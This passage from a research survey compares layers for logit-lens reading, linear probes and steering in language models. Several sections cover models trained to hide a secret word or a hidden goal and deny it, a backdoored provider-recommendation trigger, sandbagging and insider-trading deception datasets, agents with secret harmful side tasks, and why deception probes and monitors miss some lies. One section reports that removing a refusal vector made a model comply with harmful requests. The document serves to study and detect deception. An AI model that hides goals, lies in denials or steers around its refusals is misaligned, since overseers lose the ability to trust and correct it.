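In GPT-J, removing only the attention from the late layers helped as much as removing the entire layers. Some attention heads in those layers attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their false labels. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, with almost no loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

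The table also shows that the effect can be modest. Stopping early recovered about 37% of the accuracy that GPT-J had lost. In GPT-NeoX the gain was 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed overthinking more consistently: its predictions at layer 19 of 32 were better than its final ones on all 14 datasets. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that stopping early also improved accuracy on harmful prompts for most of its datasets.

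This supports reading the middle layers for what the model would have said without the misleading prompt. Whether that counts as what it knows depends on the task. A user who deliberately swaps the labels wants the model to follow the new pattern, so the final answer is the right one. A monitor can't determine from the middle layers' answer whether the prompt is misleading or the user swapped the labels on purpose, but a large change in the answer between the middle and final layers could be a reason to look more closely.

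### A secret word that the model never writes

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether hidden states could reveal a piece of knowledge without a list of options, whereas the monitors in the experiments above had to choose between two possible answers. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. Each copy gives hints about its word but never writes it or confirms a correct guess. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

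In one copy, whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30 to 37 of 42, or 71–88% of depth. The probability often peaked at small words such as "a" and "the". Cywiński and colleagues read all the copies at layer 32 (76%). They averaged each token's logit-lens probability over the response, removed the words the model had actually written, and took the top remaining candidates.

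| Method | Secret found in at least 1 of 10 attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens at layer 32, top candidate | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens at layer 32, top five | 75% | 35% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", after a few turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
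| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

So knowledge that a model is hiding can be read as an output word well past the middle of the network, even if the model never says that word. Someone who assumed that late layers show only what the model will say would have missed this. The layers involved are still before the very end of the network.

The best method had another model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, read the hints and guess the word, without using any hidden states. This isn't surprising, since the hints exist to let someone guess it. A model hiding a harmful goal would have no reason to drop hints about it. Still, the finding raises a problem for every result of this kind, because information in the hidden states may also be available to anyone who reads the output carefully enough.

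### Do hidden states know more than the output?

Comparisons between hidden states and outputs often use only part of the information in the output. For example, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. But the linear model had labels to learn from, and the written answer leaves out the probabilities of all the other possible answers, which might have worked just as well as the hidden states.

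In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report large gains, but their comparison has a similar weakness. They used 50 multiple-choice questions to find the difference-of-means direction between correct and wrong answers at about 70% of the model's depth, then used that direction to choose answers to new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, this method was correct 80% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 48% for the model's output.

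The output score in that comparison was the average log-probability of the words in each answer, given the question but not the other options. This score depends partly on how naturally an answer is worded, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can rank below a wrong one in a common phrasing. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the model would say if given the question with all four options.

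The advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question, then used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the answer the model gave without random sampling. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this result to the difference in format between the short answers the direction came from and the longer ones the model wrote.

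The direction's largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Such questions seem the most likely to make a model say something false when it has the facts to reject it. But the direction may also have learned how that dataset words its true answers. In three small models, a direction trained on the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while one trained on TruthfulQA gained 38 to 45. If the science-trained direction had captured truth in general, it should have transferred better.

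Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, make the comparison more systematically. They make their output-only detector as strong as they can by combining the wording of the question and answer, token probabilities, and the consistency of the model's repeated answers. They then add a linear probe at 70% of the model's depth and measure how much better the combination detects errors.

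They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model recalls the official identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and an error is an identifier that doesn't exist. The other is multiple choice. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
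| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The largest gain, Llama's, fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when Li and colleagues included the full explanation on the output side instead of only the chosen option. Qwen's gain hardly changed because it usually gives just a letter, whereas Llama usually explains its choice.

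The gains for recall are small partly because there is little room to improve. When the output alone scores 0.989, hidden states can add at most 0.011. As a share of the gap to a perfect score, the four gains are 14%, 14%, 16% and 24% (17% for the last with Llama's full explanation). So hidden states add a modest amount in every case, and the difference between the tasks is much smaller than it looks.

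The recall baseline also had an unusual advantage because the same identifier could appear in both the training and test data. A detector could therefore learn which invented identifiers a model tends to repeat. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. This wouldn't help with invented identifiers absent from the training data, and Li and colleagues say their data can't show how well the detectors would do on those.

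These results weaken the claim that models have knowledge their output doesn't reveal more than they weaken the case for probes. The output-only detector has to run the model several times on each question, while a probe reuses states the model has already computed. On multiple choice, the hidden state alone also did better than the full output-only detector. A developer who wants a monitor that uses little compute can therefore still prefer the probe, even if a careful reader of the output could find most of the same information.

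### A late probe that reads the first word

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared how well probes could predict two properties from the same hidden states, taken at the end of the prompt before the model had written anything. The first was whether the model would answer correctly, and the second was whether it would refuse or make something up when it didn't.

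The test used 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Kazei also trained classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, its length and any year it mentioned, to find out what the hidden states contributed. A question about 2025, for example, is more likely to get a refusal whatever is in the hidden states.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal probe improved steadily up to the deepest layer, where it beat the question features by 7.4 percentage points. The correctness probe peaked around the middle and never beat the question features by more than 3 points, which is within the noise. This fits the idea that late layers are the ones to monitor for what a model will say.

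The refusal probe detects the first word of a refusal. When Kazei multiplied the probe's direction by the unembedding, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". Adding the direction to the final state made the model start this way on almost all of 30 questions it had answered wrongly, but only 30% of its answers became real refusals. In the rest, it went on to give an answer. Forcing the first word without changing the hidden states had about the same effect.

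The deepest state Kazei probed is the one after the final normalisation, so the next-token probabilities contain nearly everything a linear probe can read there. A developer could get much the same warning without a probe by checking the probability of "As". This suggests that the last state offers little beyond the output probabilities to a monitor that predicts what the model will say. The main reason to train a probe there would be to find the relevant words automatically.

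The weak result for correctness doesn't hold for every model. On two other question sets, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question features by 21 to 25 points, and it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common class when Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on one of those sets, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's later training, which included teaching it to refuse questions it tends to answer confidently but wrongly. Such training would favor an internal signal of whether the model knows the answer. If that explanation is right, the value of a knowledge probe depends on how developers trained the model as well as on the layer, and a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

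### Deception probes at different depths

A deception monitor needs to detect when the model knows its statement is false. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and declined slightly towards the end. At the peak, probes reached about 80% on the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and about 90% on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

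That peak is in the same range as the best layers for plain truth in Qwen2.5. The slight decline also fits the results from the quirky models, where the truth was still readable at the end of the network. But Boxo and colleagues told the models which answer to defend, so a probe could partly be detecting that instruction. They acknowledge that this setup may not capture real deception.

They also found that deception corresponds to many directions, not just one. After training a probe, they removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another, repeating this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest model. With so many directions available, two training sets can easily produce different probes, and some of those will work only on the data they were trained on.

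*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows this happening at a middle layer, layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on detecting strategic deception with linear probes. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on a third test about *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained directly on the three test sets scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the layer contained the information in every case.

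The role-playing data could have produced a better probe. Yoo and Skapars described the states by the 100 directions along which they varied most, then searched for a small subset that transferred well. With 8 to 15 of those directions, a probe trained only on role-playing nearly matched the probes trained on the tests, but the search needed labelled test examples. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what they responded to, without seeing any test data, the worse insider-trading score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score rose only to 0.662. So reading a middle layer doesn't guarantee a general deception probe, and the choice of directions within the layer can matter as much as the choice of layer.

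Hollinsworth and colleagues address the problem with more varied training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. In most of them, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer, someone asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. The dataset includes all four combinations of answer and reply. Because "yes" is sometimes true and sometimes a lie, a probe can't succeed by reading only the reply. This removes the ambiguity that made probes on late layers unreliable in the quirky models.

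Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes read six layers spread from 30% to 90% of depth. The simplest design averages six separate linear probes, and two others combine layers and tokens in more elaborate ways. To test the probes on agents, they gave models ordinary computer tasks with a secret harmful side task, and asked after each step whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. On one set of tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at low false-alarm rates. At a 1% rate on the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the large language model Kimi K3.

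The probes also worked on lies that nobody could identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial would be honest from a model without the goal. Their most elaborate probe had a median AUROC of 0.908.

A much simpler measure did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. After the denial, the model was asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and the measure compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A model can answer "Yes" every time and still give "No" a slightly higher probability when it is lying than when it is truthful. The right question can therefore make what a model knows affect its output probabilities, which a monitor can read without a probe. The probes were still better than this measure at catching the agents' harmful steps.

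What a model "knows" can also change with the situation. One of the eight models had learned to recommend a particular cloud provider to business customers but behave normally with free users. When the user appeared to be a business customer, the probe separated lies from honest denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the user appeared to be a free user, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal of recommending the provider when it is talking to free users. If so, no choice of layer would help, and an auditor would have to recreate the situation that triggers the behaviour before asking the model about it.

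Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer from 30% to 90% of depth, and planned to discard any layer whose training loss was above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69). They discarded none, since the worst layer's loss was 0.51. This is some evidence that all these layers help to detect lies once the training data include labelled examples of them. But training loss measures only how well a probe fits the examples it was trained on, so it doesn't show which layer would be most reliable on a kind of lie that the developer hadn't thought to include.

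## Disputed point: at which depth does steering work?

Steering may fail to prevent a lie at a layer where a probe can detect one, because a probe works wherever the information is readable, but steering works only if the rest of the model responds to the added vector. Developers usually steer near the middle of the network. Billa argues that for many concepts steering there has no effect, and only steering at a late layer works.

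### Why the middle is the usual choice

One argument for the middle is the familiar one that many later layers can still act on a vector added there.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how later layers change the effect of a steering vector. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic and recorded how the prompt shifted the hidden states. They then removed the prompt, added a steering vector at layer 16 (57% of depth), and measured the distance between the steered and prompted states, divided by the size of the prompt's shift. Without steering, this ratio is 1. At layer 16 it was above 1, so the vector had moved the states further from the prompted ones. In later layers it dropped below 1, so those layers had made the vector's effect more like that of a real instruction.

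The other argument is about length. Each later layer works on a normalised copy of the state, so the effect of a push depends on how far it turns the state. A push at right angles to the state turns it by

angle = arctan(length of push / length of state)

A push of 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only 3.

Hidden states get longer with depth, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a simple reason. It supposes that each of L layers has added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The sum then has a typical length of √L, which is 5 after 25 layers. To overwrite what is there, a layer must now add a vector of length about 5 instead of 1, which makes the state longer still. If every layer adds a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the current state, the length grows by a factor of √1.09, or 1.044,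 per layer, and by a factor of about 4 over 32 layers.

Measured growth varies a lot. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude as common, but it counts from the input embeddings, and only growth between the middle and late layers matters for choosing between them for steering. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives a rise from 9 to 942 in Llama-3.2-1B, but that figure is hard to use because it places the second value at layer 31, and the model has only 16 layers.

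In Billa's own data, the response weakens at most late layers. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, Billa added small random vectors and divided the change in the logits by the length of the vector. This ratio fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, but it jumped to 1,469 at the last layer, which the argument from length can't explain.

The argument from length also applies only to a steering vector of fixed length. A difference of means computed at a late layer tends to be longer, because the states there are longer. If it grows in proportion to the states, adding it turns them by the same angle at every depth. Growing states are therefore a weak reason to avoid late layers, though they are a good reason not to reuse one vector at the same strength at every layer.

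### Refusal and images

The best-known measurements favor the middle layers. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, one layer at a time. The models had to choose between a refusal and a compliant answer, labeled (A) and (B). Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers in all three models. In the largest model, the same layer was best for both increasing and reducing refusal, while in the smallest the best layers were two apart.

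The effect was weaker in larger models. On the curve that Ali and colleagues fitted, the peak effect was about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. They suggest that a larger model does more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the effect of steering. If so, having many layers left would be a disadvantage as well as an advantage. The curve is little evidence, since it has three constants and they fitted it to three models. They also caution that they tested only refusal.

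He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary difference-of-means steering with their own method, which splits the hidden state into thousands of narrower features and changes only the relevant ones. Both methods raised refusals of harmful requests most at about layers 8 to 13 of 26, or 31–50% of depth. The unsteered model already refused 94% of 200 harmful requests, and steering at layer 10 raised this to 99% with the ordinary method and 100% with theirs. With so little room to improve, a few prompts could change which layer looks best.

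Experiments with images give a clearer reason why late steering can fail. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images, which it receives as extra tokens. They made 50 steering vectors from random pairs of image classes and added them at the image tokens. In one case, they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", and the model described a picnic. Vectors of the same size had less effect when added at deeper layers.

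To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens' hidden states to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. By then the text tokens apparently already held the image information needed for the description, so changing the image tokens had little effect. Coherence is a loose measure, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well, but the steering results point the same way. Linear probes could identify the image from these tokens throughout the network, so the late states contained information that the model no longer used.

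This result concerns steering at *earlier* tokens, which can influence the output only through attention in later layers. Steering at the last token, from which the model predicts the next word, can still change that word even when applied in a late layer.

Steering in the last layers may change only the output word. Researchers who searched for a refusal direction in 2024 discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because these might act on particular words rather than on the decision to refuse.

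### Billa's case for late layers

Billa turns this worry into a method. If late steering works by raising the scores of particular words, the logit lens should show where it will succeed. Billa's *accessibility score* for a layer l is

A(l) = share of prompts on which the logit lens at layer l ranks the correct next token first

On arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =", the score in Gemma-2-2B is zero up to layer 19, then rises to 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23. Computing the score requires no training or trial steering.

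A second score shows whether the answer is present in a form that the lens can't read. Billa inserts a small trained neural network before the unembedding and again counts how often the correct token comes first. Together, the two scores define three regimes:

| Logit lens finds the answer | Trained network finds the answer | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works at this layer |
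| No | Yes | A difference of means fails, but more complex methods might work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference of means works |

To test the score, Billa computed the difference of means between prompts with a chosen answer, such as "November" for lists of months, and prompts with other answers. Billa then added this vector to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. These are the increases in Gemma-2-2B at the layer with the highest score and at the middle layer:

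| Type of prompt | Layer with highest score | Increase there | Increase at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 0.157 | 0.000 |
| Word changes, such as opposites | 24 | 0.386 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.239 | 0.006 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Steering at the middle layer had essentially no effect on any of them. Steering geography also failed at its highest-scoring layer, which was the last one, but worked a few layers earlier. The exact effect sizes are uncertain, since Billa reports an increase of 0.350 for sequences at layer 24 in another comparison.

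Billa also asked which concepts can be steered at all, using 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia". For each family, Billa compared the highest accessibility score at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B. Scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well (0.85), so a developer could screen concepts on a small model first.

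A probe is a poor guide to where steering works by comparison. Logistic regression could tell the two groups of prompts apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first, but for sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability by only 0.004. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the large number of coordinates, which lets a probe separate almost any two groups. That can't be the whole reason, because the accuracy was measured on prompts the probe wasn't trained on. More likely, the probe detects the words of the prompt. A list of months that should continue with "November" usually contains "October", and a probe can detect that before the model has computed what comes next.

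The same problem affects the trained network in Billa's second score. It got more than half of the sequences right from layer 1 onwards, but it could learn there that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday", so its success doesn't show that the model already had the answer. This makes the middle row of the regimes table less certain than the other evidence. Billa leaves testing more complex steering methods to future work.

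### How much the score predicts

All the answers in these tests are single tokens, and the score and the measure of success are closely related. The logit lens ranks "Paris" first when the state has a large dot product with the unembedding row for "Paris". Steering near the output raises the probability of "Paris" when the added vector has a large dot product with the same row. If the remaining layers add little, the score and the measure of success are almost certain to agree.

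The score and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the network, which would make them correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Across 130 combinations of layer and prompt type in Gemma-2-2B, their correlation was 0.78, which fell to 0.51 after controlling for depth. The score therefore contains some information beyond depth, but always steering at the second-to-last layer works nearly as well as using the score. The fixed choice gives an average increase of 0.186 over the five prompt types, compared with 0.191 for the layer the score selects when the last layer is excluded.

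Depth doesn't affect the correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in the same way, because they compare whole concepts. But they are higher because many concepts have both a score and an effect near zero. Among concepts that score above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The score also clearly fails to predict the effect for some concepts, such as "even" and "odd" in Gemma-2-2B. They have a moderate score of 0.27, but steering between them barely works because the vector hardly points towards either word.

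The logit lens's known bias in middle layers doesn't explain these results well. Answers were readable two to five layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens, but Billa's steering experiments at the middle layer failed regardless of what any lens showed there. The tuned lens was also a worse guide to where to steer. For analogies, steering at the layer it indicated had only 8% of the best possible effect.

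### Why facts and refusal steer at different depths

The two sets of results come from nearly the same network. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, steering refusal works best at layers 8 to 13, while in the base version, steering facts at layer 13 doesn't work at all. Neither model size nor the growth of hidden states can explain this contrast. It most likely arises because one set of experiments tried to change refusal and the other tried to change facts, though chat training and differences in method may also contribute.

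In one of Billa's demonstrations, a vector was meant to shift answers from "London" to "Paris". At layer 22, it made Gemma-2-2B continue "The capital of England is" with "Paris, the capital of France is Paris". The continuation ends with a true fact about France, so the model doesn't seem to have acquired a new belief about England. At layer 13, the same method left the output unchanged.

Refusal is different because no single word expresses it. A refusal can open with "I can't", "Sorry" or an explanation of the law, and the model has to keep refusing for the rest of the answer. Steering in the middle layers can change the decision before later layers turn it into words, while steering at the very end has to change the words directly. In the earlier Qwen3-1.7B example, a vector added to the final state made nearly all answers open like a refusal, but only 30% became real refusals.

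In Ali and colleagues' test, Llama 2 expressed its refusals as a single letter, yet steering still worked best in the middle layers, so the length of the answer doesn't determine the best depth. If the letter for refusal varies from question to question, pushing the model towards "A" helps on some questions and hurts on others, whereas pushing it towards refusing helps on all of them. Steering the late layers suits cases where the developer knows the exact word in advance.

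In Billa's experiments, adding a vector at the middle layers didn't change the model's factual answer. This counts against the simplest form of the view that middle and late layers hold the same content in different coordinates. If later layers only translated the middle state into the coordinates of the output, they would translate the added vector too, and the answer would change. Instead, later attention layers may retrieve information from "England" in the prompt again and restore "London". The difference of means may also not match the directions later layers use for the fact, or late suppression neurons may weaken the vector's effect. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

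The choice of direction probably matters a lot. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues changed answers to multi-step questions by erasing the Jacobian lens's directions for unspoken concepts. So some interventions before the output can affect facts, even if a simple difference of means fails at layer 13 of a small model.

Steering refusal at a late layer can also work. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa subtracted a refusal vector at layer 13, and the model began to comply with harmful requests. The same change at the first layer did nothing. But Billa compared full answers only at these two layers, and the probability of complying was already high when steering from layer 8, so this doesn't show that late layers are better than the middle. Billa ranked the layers by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts, because the accessibility score doesn't apply to refusal,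 which has no single correct next token.

### Searching for the layer

If the best depth depends on the concept, a fixed rule for choosing the layer will sometimes make a usable steering vector look useless. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search for the layer and the steering strength together. Each trial takes a lot of computation, because the steered model must write answers and another language model must grade them.

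To narrow the search, they use a measure that involves no output words. For each concept, they take 500 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call for the behaviour, and subtract one hidden state from the other at the last token of the prompt. The *alignment* of a layer is the average cosine similarity between all of its difference vectors. For example, (4, 0) and (3, 1) have a similarity of 0.95, so one steering vector can work for both prompts. The similarity between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is 0, and their average, (2, 2), matches neither of them well.

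Steering was much more likely to work well at layers with high alignment, and different behaviours peaked at different depths. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 best-aligned layers, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best result the search found. The final result stayed nearly as good, which matters more than the shorter search, since any rule that excludes layers would shorten it.

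Some concepts remained hard to steer. Their useful direction changed systematically from one question to the next, and no choice of layer fully compensated for that. The more the direction changed, the worse the best steering result tended to be (a correlation of −0.46).

Unlike Billa's score, alignment can be computed for behaviours that have no single correct word, such as sycophancy. It ranks the layers to try, but the steering strength must still be found by trial and error.

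### Steering every layer

Another option is to avoid the choice by adding a vector at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. They trained the vectors to reproduce the shifts in hidden states that a prompt for the trait would cause. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so they compared how strongly the answers showed each trait at equal coherence, on scales of 0 to 100:

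| Model | One layer, coherence 80 | All layers, coherence 80 | One layer, coherence of prompting | All layers, coherence of prompting | Prompting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 98.9 | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.9 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 96.1 | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

Steering every layer worked far better than steering one, and in two of the three models it beat the prompt whose effect it was imitating. For the two larger models, the single layer was the one earlier work had found most effective for these traits, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap.

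Part of the gap came from using the same strength at every token. A prompt changes some tokens' states a lot and others hardly at all. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the single-layer method to vary its strength from token to token in the same way, its scores at a coherence of 80 rose to 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3. On a test of following formatting instructions in Mistral-7B, the best single-layer version scored slightly higher than the corresponding all-layer version (62.7% against 61.1%). In Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer version followed more instructions, but coherence fell from 95.5 to 82.3.

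In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) found that steering at all layers worked better than steering at one layer in two models, but worse in a third. They fine-tuned models to use analogies, bullet points or pompous language, estimated how the fine-tuning would shift the hidden states, and added those shifts to the original model as steering vectors. Going from one layer to all layers raised the average success rate from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma-4-E2B. In Mistral-7B, the average fell from 42.5% to 35.4%, and the rate for analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. The all-layer version also used a different set of fine-tuned weights, so the number of layers may not account for all of these differences.

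Steering every layer risks adding the same change several times. Suppose the full difference between two behaviours is d at every layer. Adding d after layer 10 moves the state by d, and the residual stream carries that change forward. Adding d again after layer 11 brings the total to 2d, and after five layers it is 5d. Heyman and Vandeputte trained all the vectors together, so the later ones can shrink to allow for the earlier ones. Vectors computed separately for each layer have no such correction, so a developer would need to reduce their strength.

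### One layer to detect, another to steer

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose the layers for detection and steering separately. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and studied deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. For detection, they took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC for a difference-of-means probe. For steering, they looked for the best block of five neighbouring layers:

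| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (38%) | 11–15 (34–47%) |
| High-stakes situations | 20 (63%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |
| Sycophancy | 19 (59%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |

For two of the three behaviours, the best steering layers came well before the best detection layer, so a developer who steers at the layer where the probe works best would miss them.

The method favours early steering layers, though. Bajwa and Poesio gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. With D as the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", they measured

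effect = (D steered − D absent) / (D present − D absent)

where "absent" and "present" refer to unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. If these give −0.6 and 0.4, and steering gives −0.1, the effect is 0.5, halfway between the two. But the model answers at the end of the prompt, so a change to the transcript can reach the answer only through attention in later layers. The same limit applied to the image tokens, where late steering also did little.

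Changing the model's judgement of a transcript also didn't reliably change its behaviour. When another language model graded the steered model's own replies, the scores were mostly flat on the unfamiliar test sets. On high-stakes conversations, the strongest push moved the judgement by more than the full difference, with an effect of 1.34, but the behaviour score rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy about arithmetic, one setting raised the behaviour score from about 1 to 9.4 while the judgement moved the wrong way, though coherence at that setting was only 4.2 out of 10. So layers 6 to 10 are the best place to change the model's judgement of a transcript, but the best place to change its behaviour could be elsewhere.

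If a developer steers at layers 6 to 10 and monitors the same model at layer 19, the probe reads states that the steering has already changed. A threshold chosen on unsteered runs may then give too many or too few alarms, so the developer should test the probe again with steering on.
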